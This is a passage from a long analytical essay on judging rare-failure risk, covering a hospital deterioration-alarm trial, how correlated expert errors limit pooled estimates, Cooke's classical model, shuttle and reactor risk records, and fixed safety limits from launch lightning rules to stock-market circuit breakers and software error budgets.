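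*Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reported that the trial covered 60,893 hospital stays, about half of them with the alarm, in 74 units across two American health systems. The researchers randomised whole units so that staff would not use the alarm for one patient and ignore it for the next.

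After statistical adjustment, patients in the units with the alarm died at a 35.6% lower rate during their stay (hazard ratio 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78). The share of patients who died did not necessarily fall by the same percentage. The risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower, and patients were about 25% more likely to have an unexpected transfer to intensive care.

The original paper also reported that hospital stays were 11.2% shorter, but a later correction reduced this to about 4%. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, give the corrected ratio as 0.96, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 0.99.

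The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed intensive care transfers among the bad outcomes that the alarm was supposed to reduce. In the trial, transfers increased while deaths fell. Earlier treatment would explain both changes and is the most natural reading, but the researchers had not predicted that pattern.

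CONCERN combines a fixed formula with expert judgement. The formula gives the same charting the same weight at any hour, but its information comes from nurses who have already noticed something, and without their judgement it would have very little to combine. The result fits Dawes's view that experts should identify the relevant signs and a formula should combine them. The trial compared this combination with usual care, which also included skilled nurses, so it cannot show how well the formula or the nurses' judgement would do without the other.

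In *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two sources of information. They used records from intensive care units in 208 American hospitals to predict deaths and cardiac arrests 12 hours ahead. On average, nurses had recorded heart rate about 38 times for patients who later deteriorated, compared with 25 times for the others.

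| Information used | Deteriorating patients it flagged | Flagged patients who deteriorated |
|---|---|---|
| Vital-sign score | 24% | 12% |
| How often nurses recorded observations | 23% | 19% |
| Both | 28% | 26% |

The combination did better than either source alone. Part of its advantage over the vital-sign score may be because the researchers fitted the combined formula to their data but used a standard threshold for the score. The combined formula still missed 72% of the patients who deteriorated, and about three in four of its alarms were false.

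A system like this mainly measures human judgement, and Goodhart's law applies to it too, because it can change the behaviour it relies on. If a hospital orders hourly checks for everyone, frequent charting no longer signals worry. Nurses who know that extra entries raise the score might add them to get a doctor's attention, or leave them out to avoid a fuss.

Other trials give little reason to expect such a large effect from every alarm. Yin and colleagues reviewed 28 randomised trials up to 2026 and pooled the data on deaths from the most comparable ones. Compared with standard care, the odds ratio for death was 0.91 (plausible range 0.35 to 2.30) for alarms based on fixed rules and 1.22 (0.61 to 2.31) for those based on predictive models, so either type could prevent many deaths or lead to some additional ones. The pooled figures leave out CONCERN, whose units included intensive care.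 No trial had randomised patients between the two types of alarm.

Judgement can also interfere with the trials. In one of the 28, only some beds had a screen showing each patient's predicted risk, and staff tended to move the patients who seemed sickest into those beds. This was reasonable for the patients, but it made the groups hard to compare.

### How far a patient resembles a power grid

A deteriorating patient and an overloaded grid both have reserves that hide trouble at first. In both, several readings can drift towards danger while each stays within its limit, and a failure puts more strain on the parts that still work. An alarm also achieves nothing in either case unless someone responds, as MERIT found.

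The biggest difference between hospital wards and power grids is how much practice staff get. A ward nurse sees many patients deteriorate and usually learns within hours or days whether a worry was justified. A grid controller gets that kind of feedback only for small faults. CONCERN's success therefore supports using the judgement of people who have met the danger many times, but is much weaker evidence for trusting people who have never seen it. Human bodies are also much alike, so what staff learn from one patient usually helps with the next, while two power grids may differ in ways that change how a failure spreads.

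False alarms also have different consequences. An unnecessary call to a ward takes some of an emergency team's time, whereas an unnecessary shutdown can leave a city without power or delay a launch by weeks. A threshold that suits a hospital could therefore be far too cautious for a grid. However, failing to raise a necessary alarm usually harms one patient on a ward but can harm millions of people on a grid.

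Large cascades are also so rare that a similar trial on them would be almost impossible. Suppose one decision in 10,000 leads to a large cascade, and a better method would halve that rate. A trial would need about 940,000 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At about 6 events per 1,000 patients, roughly the rate in MERIT, detecting a halving would take about 16,000 patients, or more after allowing for similarities between patients in the same hospital.

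Grid operators could compare fixed limits with expert judgement in a trial on small cascades, which happen often enough to compare their numbers. But fewer small blackouts can come with more large ones, as in some of the simulated grids, so the method that prevented more small blackouts in the trial could be the more dangerous one.

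## How accurate pooled expert estimates of rare failures are

Large cascades are too rare for trials, so an organisation usually has to rely on experts to estimate how likely they are. It can pool several estimates to reduce the error and, over decades, compare them with what happened. Space flight and nuclear power have two of the longest records for that comparison.

### Why extra experts soon stop helping

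Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose n experts are right on average and each estimate has variance v. If their errors are independent, the average has variance v/n. If the errors of any two experts have correlation c, the variance of the average is

v × [1 + (n − 1)c] / n

*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) sets this equal to the variance for a smaller, independent panel, which gives the effective number of independent experts:

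n / [1 + (n − 1)c]

A panel of 16 experts with c at 0.5 is equivalent to 16/8.5, or about 1.9, independent experts. A panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/c independent experts.

| Experts on the panel | Worth if c = 0 | Worth if c = 0.2 | Worth if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 16 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 1.98 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2 |

Experts who have studied the same data or trained in the same places share causes of error. The redundant reactor channels likewise shared a cause of failure, which made a third channel almost useless.

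Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, measured the correlation between experts in past panels by checking whether each expert's middle estimate was above or below the true value. Eight experts on how radioactive material spreads through the air had an average correlation of about 0.55, so together they were worth about 1.65 independent experts. All eight estimates were too low on 8 of the 23 questions. If the experts' errors had been independent, the expected number of such questions would have been less than one. Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in only about half of their panels, mostly those that had answered the most questions, so the others may have answered too few to reveal a correlation.

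AI models that judge other models' answers also make overlapping errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, created ten judges by giving five small models two styles of prompt each, and found that the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were equivalent to only about 1.4, because they tended to make their few mistakes on the same questions.

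The formula for how many independent experts a panel is worth applies to averages, and a majority vote can be more accurate than it suggests. Suppose that the experts all copy one opinion half the time and vote independently otherwise, and that each is right 60% of the time in both cases. The correlation between their votes is 0.5, so by the formula a very large panel is worth two independent experts. Two independent experts who settled disagreements by tossing a coin would be right 60% of the time. The large panel's majority would be right about 80% of the time, because it is almost always right when the votes are independent and right 60% of the time when they are copied.

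Davis-Stober (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, calls a crowd wise if its combined estimate has a smaller expected squared error than the estimate of a member picked at random. If every member is equally likely to be picked, a simple average never does worse than the random pick, even when members' errors are correlated. This is a weak standard when one member knows far more than the rest, and the organisation would then do better to find out who that is.

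### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a risk analyst at Delft University of Technology, developed a method called the "classical model", which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Colson and Cooke (2017) describe how it works in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*.

1. Analysts write seed questions from the experts' field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analysts know them or soon will. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, each panel answered between 7 and 17.
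2. For each question, every expert gives a middle value, a low value with a 5% chance that the truth is lower, and a high value with a 5% chance that the truth is higher.
3. The analysts score each expert's calibration, which is the probability that someone whose stated percentages were correct would do at least this badly by chance. For example, the truth should fall outside an expert's 90% ranges about once in 10 questions. The chance of three or more misses is about 7%, and the chance of seven or more is about 1 in 110,000.
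4. They score informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert who says that a valve will last between a minute and a thousand years is well calibrated but no help.
5. They multiply the two scores to get a weight, but give no weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off. They choose the cut-off that gives the combined panel its best score on the seed questions.
6. They use the weights to average the experts' answers to the real question.

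An invented panel shows the effect.

| Expert | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 62.5% |
| B | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 37.5% |
| C | 0.0001 | 3 | 0.0003 | None (below the cut-off) |

Expert C sounds the most certain and would get a third of the weight in a simple average. Experts like C are common. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate.

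Colson and Cooke tested the method by setting the weights with about 80% of each study's seed questions and scoring the panel on the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least 26 wins would be about 0.001. However, the gain came entirely from narrower ranges. The weighted panels were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration scores were about a quarter lower. Because the method multiplies the two scores, the weighted panels still scored higher overall. A safety manager might not consider that an improvement, since a range that is too narrow can leave out the worst case.

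Critics have questioned the evidence for Cooke's weights from the start. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 earlier studies, but as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, the researchers had tested the weights with the same score and questions they had used to set them. Robert Clemen instead left out one question at a time when setting the weights, then tested them on that question. Cooke's weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which was not statistically significant. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they extended the sample to 40.

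Colson and Cooke reply that Clemen's test is unfair because leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight just before the test on that question. This is a real flaw, but Cooke invented the method, and his own test still uses the method's own score. A different measure gives some support for weighting. Justin Eggstaff and two co-workers analysed the older studies and found that the weighted panel's middle estimate was closer to the truth than the equally weighted panel's in 74% of comparisons.

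The cut-off may be the weakest part of Cooke's method. In simulations with eight experts and 20 seed questions, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) found that choosing the best cut-off gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts and improved answers to new questions little or not at all. Weights without a cut-off reduced the error by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) tested a rival method on the 45 earlier studies and found that it was almost certainly better than equal weights but had only a 66% probability of being better than Cooke's.

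For rare disasters, a bigger difficulty is that the seed questions have to be about something other than the disasters themselves. An expert might estimate valve pressures very well and still have no idea how often a reactor melts down, just as Kahneman and Klein's firefighters knew ordinary fires but not skyscraper fires.

### The space shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100.

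Estimates of the chance of failure for the main engines alone varied as widely. Managers said 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. NASA argued in one document that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether that meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, or about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought mature rockets might achieve 1 in 50.

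NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two orbiters, Challenger and Columbia. If the risk of loss had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been about 1 in a million. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been 39%, so their estimate fits the overall record well. But two losses are too few to determine the average rate precisely, and it could have been anywhere from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19.

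The engineers may still have been far too optimistic about the early flights. NASA's retrospective study, *Shuttle Risk Progression by Flight*, applied the agency's latest risk model, which drew on everything learned since, to the shuttle as it was at earlier dates. In *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, Pearlman (2011) quoted a Florida Today report that the study put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, and 1 in 90 by the end. If those figures are right, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss. NASA may have been lucky, or the study may have overestimated the early risk.

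Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the space shuttle's risk hardly changed over the first 25 flights and fell substantially only after events such as the two accidents had revealed the main causes of that risk. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report that when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the fuel tank's foam, more debris hit the shuttle and the total risk rose by about 80%.

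Pressure on managers explains only part of the error. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that even a detailed risk analysis just before the Challenger flight would have put the risk at about a fifth of its true level, because nobody yet understood the dangers that destroyed Challenger and Columbia. Other new rockets show a similar gap between estimated and actual risk. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, attribute this gap to risk analyses that describe a mature vehicle whose early faults engineers have already found and fixed.

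Experts can also overestimate the risk of failure. According to *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, NASA's early estimates of the risk to Apollo were so high that the agency stopped making them to avoid alarming the public. Apollo then landed on the Moon six times without losing a crew in space.

### Nuclear reactors

In 1966, General Electric calculated that one of its reactors had a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure each year, because three major subsystems would all have to fail and each would fail only once in 100 years. That multiplication leaves out common-cause failures. If they made up 10% of each subsystem's failures, all three would fail together about once in 1,000 years.

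The Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975, traced the sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's core, estimated the probability of each and added them up. The total was 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Three years later the NRC said it did not regard the study's estimates of overall risk as reliable.

By about 2012 the world's power reactors had run for some 15,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the expected number of core melts over that time would be 0.75. More than that have occurred, but researchers disagree about how many.

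| Count | Core melts | Rate per reactor-year | Multiple of the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and colleagues | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 1 in 3,700 | 5 |
| Raju, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 1 in 2,500 | 8 |
| Raju, with Fukushima as three accidents | 8 | 1 in 1,900 | 10 |

Every count of severe nuclear accidents includes Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) adds a 1967 accident in Scotland. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) omits that accident but includes partial meltdowns at two French reactors and one in East Germany.

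The three reactor meltdowns at Fukushima can count as three accidents or one, depending on the question. Raju counts three when calculating a rate per reactor, because each reactor contributed its own years of operation to the total. Rose and Sweeting count one, because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns and the usual statistical tests assume that accidents are independent.

The strength of the evidence against the 1975 estimate depends heavily on how many core melts are counted. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least three core melts would be about 4%, and the chance of at least four about 0.7%. The estimate also concerned American reactors, and only one of those, at Three Mile Island, melted down. The United States had about 3,700 reactor-years of operation, so even at the study's rate there was a 17% chance of at least one meltdown. The American record alone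 therefore can't show that the study was wrong.

Most of the excess may come from causes the study left out. Benjamin and colleagues note that its analysts did not include the poor control-room instruments that made Three Mile Island worse, and that the operators' actions at Chernobyl were outside the scope of the risk analyses of the time. Excluding those two accidents leaves Fukushima as the only core melt from a known type of risk, which gives a rate of 1 in 15,000. This is close to the study's figure, though a rate based on one accident is very uncertain.

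Manufacturers now give much lower figures for new designs. Areva estimated 1 core-damage accident in about 1.4 million reactor-years for its EPR, and Westinghouse 1 in about 2 million for its AP1000. Raju argues that the accident record rules out such low rates even if safety has improved exponentially. The argument is convincing for the world's reactors as a whole but less so for a new design, because nearly all the accidents happened in older designs. The new designs have run for far too few years to test the manufacturers' figures directly.

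### The rule of three

How many successes would it take to confirm such a figure? If each run has a probability p of failure, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record still allows at 95% confidence. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is

p ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this rule of three to surgeons who have done more than 30 operations without a particular complication. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without the complication can say only that its risk is probably below 1%.

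NASA would have needed 300,000 shuttle flights without a loss, or one a day for about 820 years, to support the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. It had 24 before Challenger. By the exact formula, a risk as high as 1 in 8.5 per flight was consistent with that record, so NASA could not have used it to rule out even the 1 in 10 it calculated decades later. Experience with reactors accumulates faster because there are so many of them. With 443 reactors, the number Rose and Sweeting use, it would take 68 years without a core melt to confirm a risk of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and about 6,800 years to confirm 1 in a million.

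These figures assume that every run carries the same risk, which may not hold after a redesign or a change in maintenance. The rule also gives an upper limit rather than a best estimate, so adding several limits overstates the risk, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes. Suppose a system needs ten parts, and each has passed 300 tests without failing. The limit for each part is 1%, and adding them gives 10% for the system. But if the parts fail independently, the 3,000 tests together support a limit of about 1% for the system.

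Near-failures can provide evidence much sooner than disasters can. Feynman pointed out that if the risk of losing a shuttle was not tiny, a reasonable number of flights would show troubles and near-accidents, as earlier flights had. Engineers can learn from these, but someone has to judge how close each one came to disaster.

### Numerical limits on risk

Applying a fixed limit on risk usually requires an expert estimate of that risk. The NRC's goals are a core-damage rate below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and a rate of large radioactive releases below 1 in a million. Plant instruments can't measure either rate, so analysts calculate both with models like the one behind the Reactor Safety Study.

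Suppose NASA had required a risk below 1 in 1,000 before every shuttle launch. Every flight would have passed on the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 and failed on the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. If NASA had pooled the two estimates, the result would have depended on the type of average. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200, which fails, but the geometric average (the square root of the two estimates' product) is about 1 in 3,200, which passes.

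Benjamin and colleagues propose a margin for dangers that analysts have missed or underrated. If the true risk is typically five times the estimate, a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires an estimate below 1 in 50,000. Their historical ratios for new systems vary widely. The early risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Soyuz family of rockets, which engineers developed in a great hurry, and three times for the American Atlas. For the Delta rocket, which reused proven technology, the early and known risks were about equal. A new design built under time pressure therefore needs the largest margin, but choosing its size still takes judgement.

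NASA's hydrogen limit avoids most of this difficulty because a sensor can measure the concentration directly. Capability thresholds for AI also mean that a company doesn't have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe each time it releases a model. But someone still has to judge how dangerous a given capability is, and when surveys ask AI experts where to set the thresholds, nobody can yet check the answers against outcomes. Because Honeycutt refused to state a probability of losing the Artemis II crew, no numerical limit on that risk could have decided the launch.

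## Operating records of industries that use fixed limits

Some industries have worked for decades under limits that people can apply without estimating the chance of a disaster. Their records show how well people obey such limits and how much is lost to false alarms. They are weaker evidence of how many disasters the limits prevented, because there is seldom a similar group without the limit for comparison.

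| Rule | Main measurement | Required action |
|---|---|---|
| Lightning criteria for American rocket launches | Recent lightning, electric field at the ground, type and temperature of clouds | Wait or cancel |
| Stabilised-approach limits for airliners | Speed, path and descent rate at a set height | Abandon the landing and climb |
| Technical specifications at nuclear plants | Time that safety equipment has been out of service | Repair it in time or shut down |
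| Trading halts on stock exchanges | Change in a share index | Suspend trading |
| Error budgets for online services | Downtime in recent weeks | Stop releasing changes |

### Lightning limits for rocket launches

A rocket can trigger lightning in a cloud that would not have produced any by itself. The rocket and its hot exhaust form a long conductor, which strengthens the electric field around it. Roeder and McNamara explain in *A Survey Of The Lightning Launch Commit Criteria* that a rocket can trigger lightning in a field only a hundredth as strong as natural lightning requires. Until 1969, the only lightning rule for American launches was to avoid thunderstorm clouds. That year, lightning struck Apollo 12 twice during its launch. The crew completed the mission, and officials then wrote rules for other kinds of cloud.

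Those rules did not prevent the loss of Atlas-Centaur 67, an uncrewed rocket that took off with a military satellite on 26 March 1987. One of them banned flight through cloud 5,000 feet thick if any part of it was at freezing temperature. Bad weather had grounded the reconnaissance aircraft, so the weather team inferred the cloud's thickness and temperature from balloon data. These data did not prove a violation, and the team cleared the launch. According to The Space Review's *Weather and launch failures*, the meteorologist's final answer was "Okay, I'm go if you are." About 48 seconds after lift-off, the rocket triggered lightning that changed one word in its guidance program, and it swerved and broke up. The Los Angeles Times' *Four Lightning Bolts Linked to Electrical Failure on Rocket* put the loss at $78 million for the rocket and $83 million for the satellite.

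In *Rationales for the Lightning Launch Commit Criteria* (2016), Willett, Merceret and colleagues call the old rules very deficient but put more of the blame on how the team applied them. The team had treated the launch as safe unless the data proved it dangerous. The current rules reverse the burden of proof. The launch operator needs "clear and convincing evidence" that the weather violates none of the criteria, and the weather team, which can have eight members, must agree unanimously. A fixed limit has to specify what happens when a measurement is missing, or people will use their own judgement instead.

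NASA (2023) published the current lightning criteria for launches as a standard with 35 requirements. For example, the operator must wait 30 minutes to launch after lightning within 10 nautical miles of the flight path, and 15 minutes after a ground sensor within 5 nautical miles records an electric field of 1,000 volts per metre. Both rules have exceptions for conditions that scientists consider harmless. The standard also forbids operators from switching off an instrument to appear compliant.

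A panel of scientists recommends changes to the criteria. *A History of the Lightning Launch Commit Criteria* (Merceret, Willett and colleagues, 2010) traces the versions since the Apollo programme. Some of the numbers have little direct evidence behind them. For instance, the limits of 15 minutes and 5 nautical miles come from a committee that investigated the 1987 accident and gave no specific reason for them, and nobody has run an experiment to test them.

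Research flights have led officials to loosen some rocket launch limits and tighten others. Officials used to ban rockets from flying through cumulus clouds with tops colder than +5°C, but results from the early 1990s let them lower that limit to −5°C under some conditions. Later flights found dangerous electric fields in faint cloud that the rules treated as clear air, so in 2003 officials lowered the radar reading that defines a cloud's edge. The launch record had not revealed this mistake because rockets had flown under the looser definition without triggering lightning.

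The Good Sense Rule, the one-way override described earlier, exists because the criteria can't cover every hazard. The weather team reports any lightning hazard the criteria don't cover to the official with final authority over the launch. If that official decides the hazard threatens the rocket, they must not launch. Willett and colleagues give volcanic plumes as an example. Scientists know too little about the plumes' electrical effects to write a criterion, but a prudent operator would avoid them.

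A similar intervention over wind probably saved a rocket in California in November 1985. The scheduled balloon had found acceptable winds, but the meteorologist expected them to change and recommended launching an optional extra balloon. Others on the team protested. According to The Space Review, the new data arrived 15 minutes before the planned lift-off and showed a wind load 18% above what the rocket could withstand. The meteorologist's judgement led to the extra measurement, and the fixed limit stopped the launch.

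Roeder and McNamara report that the lightning criteria cancelled nearly 5% of launches from Cape Canaveral and delayed 35%. Each cancellation cost between $150,000 and more than $1 million. Many were probably false alarms. Weather Modification History's *Triggered lightning avoidance for space launches* attributes the high rate of false alarms partly to the rules' reliance on indirect evidence. The danger depends on the electric field along the flight path, but ground instruments can't measure it, so the rules mostly use the type and temperature of the clouds.

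Even so, the criteria would only have to prevent very few accidents to be worthwhile. The 1987 accident destroyed $161 million of equipment. If a cancellation costs $1 million, the criteria break even when one in every 161 cancelled launches would otherwise have ended in the same loss. At 30 launches a year, the rate when Roeder and McNamara wrote, cancelling 161 launches would take about a century. This calculation leaves out the cost of delays.

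NASA reports that no rocket launched in the United States has triggered or encountered lightning since 1987. The number of flights has grown a great deal since then, and Jones reports in *Record Launch Year Propels 45th Weather Squadron to Top Honors* that Cape Canaveral's weather squadron supported 109 launches in the year to September 2025. The lightning record is good evidence that launches are safe when the weather satisfies the criteria, but nobody knows how many of the cancelled launches lightning would have hit.

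It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the new limits, because officials upgraded the instruments and training after 1987 as well as changing the limits. Willett and colleagues believe that a rigorous reading of the old rules would have kept Atlas-Centaur 67 on the ground. If they are right, applying the rules more strictly may have helped more than tightening them.

### Landing limits for airliners

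Approach and landing account for about 65% of airline accidents, so airlines set limits for that part of the flight. An approach is stable if, by a set height, the aircraft is on the right path at the right speed, descending normally, with its wheels and flaps in position. If it is unstable, airline policy requires a go-around, in which the pilots abandon the landing, climb and try again.

Pilots rarely obey the rule to go around when an approach is unstable. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and only about 3% of those lead to a go-around. Pilots therefore continue about 38,800 unstable approaches to landing for every million approaches flown.

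Slides from the *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* show that 48% of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of the runway, follow unstable approaches. Since 4% of approaches are unstable, an excursion is about 22 times as likely after an unstable approach as after a stable one. Gusts may explain part of the difference because they can upset both the approach and the landing, so perfect compliance might not remove all the extra risk.

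The limit also misses the other 52% of excursions, in which the approach is stable but the flight becomes unstable during the landing. Aviation Week's *Checklist* cites the Foundation's estimate that a go-around could have prevented 83% of excursions. Pilots therefore need to be ready to abandon a landing even after the aircraft has passed the check.

*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) is the final report of a study the Foundation commissioned on why pilots deliberately break the rule. Experience gives pilots little reason to comply. Suppose, as an invented figure, that one landing in a million ends in an excursion. The risk after an unstable approach would then be about 1 in 81,000. A pilot who flies 12,000 approaches in a career would land from about 466 unstable ones, with only a 0.6% chance that any of them ends in an excursion, and so would remember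 hundreds of times when breaking the rule did no harm.

According to the project's slides, an effective policy needs managers who oversee it and crews who believe in it. The rule also relies on pilots to enforce it on themselves in the last minutes of a flight they want to finish. At a launch site, by contrast, a separate weather team applies the lightning criteria.

Curtis (2017) asked the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, to require airlines to track go-around compliance from flight data and to recommend that they set targets for it. Curtis also proposed changing "shall" to "should" in the agency's text on the elements of a stable approach. That would turn fixed requirements into recommendations and leave more to the pilots' judgement.

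Loosening a limit can make it more effective if people then follow it more often. If airlines narrowed their definition so that only the worst 10,000 approaches in a million counted as unstable, and pilots went around from half of them, go-arounds would rise from 1,200 to 5,000. If compliance stayed at 3%, they would fall to 300. The Flight Safety Foundation warns that go-arounds carry risks too, so a higher compliance rate would not by itself prove that flying had become safer.

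### Repair deadlines at nuclear plants

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made technical specifications part of every American reactor's licence. Many are deadlines. For example, if an emergency generator fails, the plant may have 72 hours to repair it before it must shut down. Others set how often staff must test equipment.

A separate deadline for each piece of equipment can't reflect every way in which failures combine. The NRC therefore lets plants apply to calculate their own deadlines, called risk-informed completion times, from a model of the whole plant. The basic calculation is

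completion time = acceptable added risk ÷ (core-damage rate during the repair − normal core-damage rate)

Suppose the acceptable added risk is 1 in 100,000 per repair and the normal core-damage rate is 1 in 50,000 a year. If losing one generator raises the rate to 1 in 5,000 a year, the plant has about 20 days to repair it. If a cooling pump is also out of service and the rate reaches 1 in 500 a year, the plant has less than 2 days. A fixed 72-hour deadline would be needlessly strict when only the generator is out and too lenient when both are out.

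The calculated deadline is still a bright-line rule, because the plant must act when the time runs out. But its accuracy depends on the model. If the model's estimate of the added risk were a fifth of the true value, the right deadline for the generator would be 4 days instead of 20. NASA's analysts would have underestimated the risk by the same factor before the Challenger flight.

Companies have an incentive to ask for more time before shutting down a reactor, since every shutdown costs them electricity sales. According to NRC guidance, the changes they proposed to deadlines and test intervals typically relaxed the limits. These proposals may have been justified, because the old limits may have been too strict and shutting down a reactor also has risks. Under another NRC initiative, a plant may run somewhat longer before certain urgent shutdowns.

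The regulator, the NRC, has scrutinized the industry's calculations. It announced a standard template for flexible deadlines in March 2012, but suspended its approval in November 2016 after staff found problems while reviewing individual plants' applications, according to its *Draft Revised Model Safety Evaluation for Traveler TSTF-505*. Revisions were still under way years later. The Technical Specifications Task Force's *Correction of TSTF-591, Revision 0* (2024) fixed an error in a further revision three months after the NRC had completed its safety evaluation. The NRC's inspection instructions (2026) require inspectors to verify that a plant's risk model matches its actual design.

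By 2018, more than 80% of operating American reactors had also taken control of many of their test intervals, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *NRC Grants Plants Flexibility in Maintenance Checks*. The NRC had cited the Byron plant in Illinois for changing intervals without a separate formal review, but later agreed that none was needed. The Institute, which represents the industry, said the original ruling would have affected more than 270 changes. Some plants have used this control very little, and one that received approval in 2011 had extended only two intervals by the end of 2017.

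Meltdowns are too rare to show whether flexible limits are as safe as fixed ones. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island in 1979, under either system. Pumps and generators fail much more often, so comparing their failure rates before and after a change to a test interval would give an earlier warning that the interval had become too long.

### Trading halts

Investors, unlike clouds and pumps, react to the limits that people set for them. American stock exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts, or circuit breakers, after the crash of October 1987. They are meant to interrupt a cascade in which falling prices lead investors to sell, and their sales push prices down further. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, describe halts as the standard tool against such runs but say that regulators often do not know how best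 to design them.

China introduced market-wide circuit breakers in January 2016. A 5% move in the main share index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day. The exchanges enforced the rule automatically, so compliance was not a problem. But the index reached the 5% threshold on two of the first four days, according to MIT Sloan, and regulators soon abolished the rule. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that the halts on 4 and 7 January failed to stabilise the market and made prices slower to adjust to new information.

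The threshold for halting trading may have hastened the price falls that triggered the halt. Investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell while they still can. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a market with a halt. As prices in the model approach the threshold, trading surges and prices swing much more widely, which makes a halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect, and data from real markets supported the model's predictions.

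An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose prices are 1 percentage point above the threshold and move randomly. If their change over the rest of the day has a standard deviation of 1 point, they have about a 32% chance of reaching the threshold. If the prospect of a halt doubles the standard deviation to 2 points, the chance rises to 62%.

China's experience can't show how large the magnet effect was, because prices might have fallen just as fast without the rule. Two halts in one week are also too few to show whether halts themselves or the chosen thresholds were the problem. Trading paused at 5% and closed for the day only 2 points later, at 7%, so investors had good reason to hurry when trading resumed. Chen and colleagues found that a halt can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on conditions.

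False alarms are a problem even with wider thresholds. After the US trading halts of March 2020, Hui Chen asked whether it had been necessary to stop the market so often during a real economic shock. If prices are falling because companies have become less valuable, a halt only postpones the fall.

### Release freezes and approval boards

Software companies release changes so often that they can learn about their rules much faster than rocket or reactor operators can. Google decides when teams may release changes partly by how much downtime their service has recently had. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* defines a service's error budget as 1 minus its availability target. A target of 99.99% allows about 4 minutes of complete downtime in four weeks. If a service uses up its budget, the team must stop releasing changes, except for urgent security fixes and repairs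 to whatever caused the errors.

The error budget is meant to settle a recurring dispute between developers, who want to release new features, and the engineers responsible for reliability. Both groups agree on the target beforehand, so they don't have to argue about each release. Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* states that the freeze is not a punishment and gives teams permission to concentrate on reliability.

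The period over which engineers measure downtime affects how long an outage stops releases. If the budget resets on the first of each month, an outage on the 2nd can stop releases for four weeks, while the same outage on the 30th may stop them for only a day. Google (2018) therefore recommends a rolling period, which treats the two outages alike.

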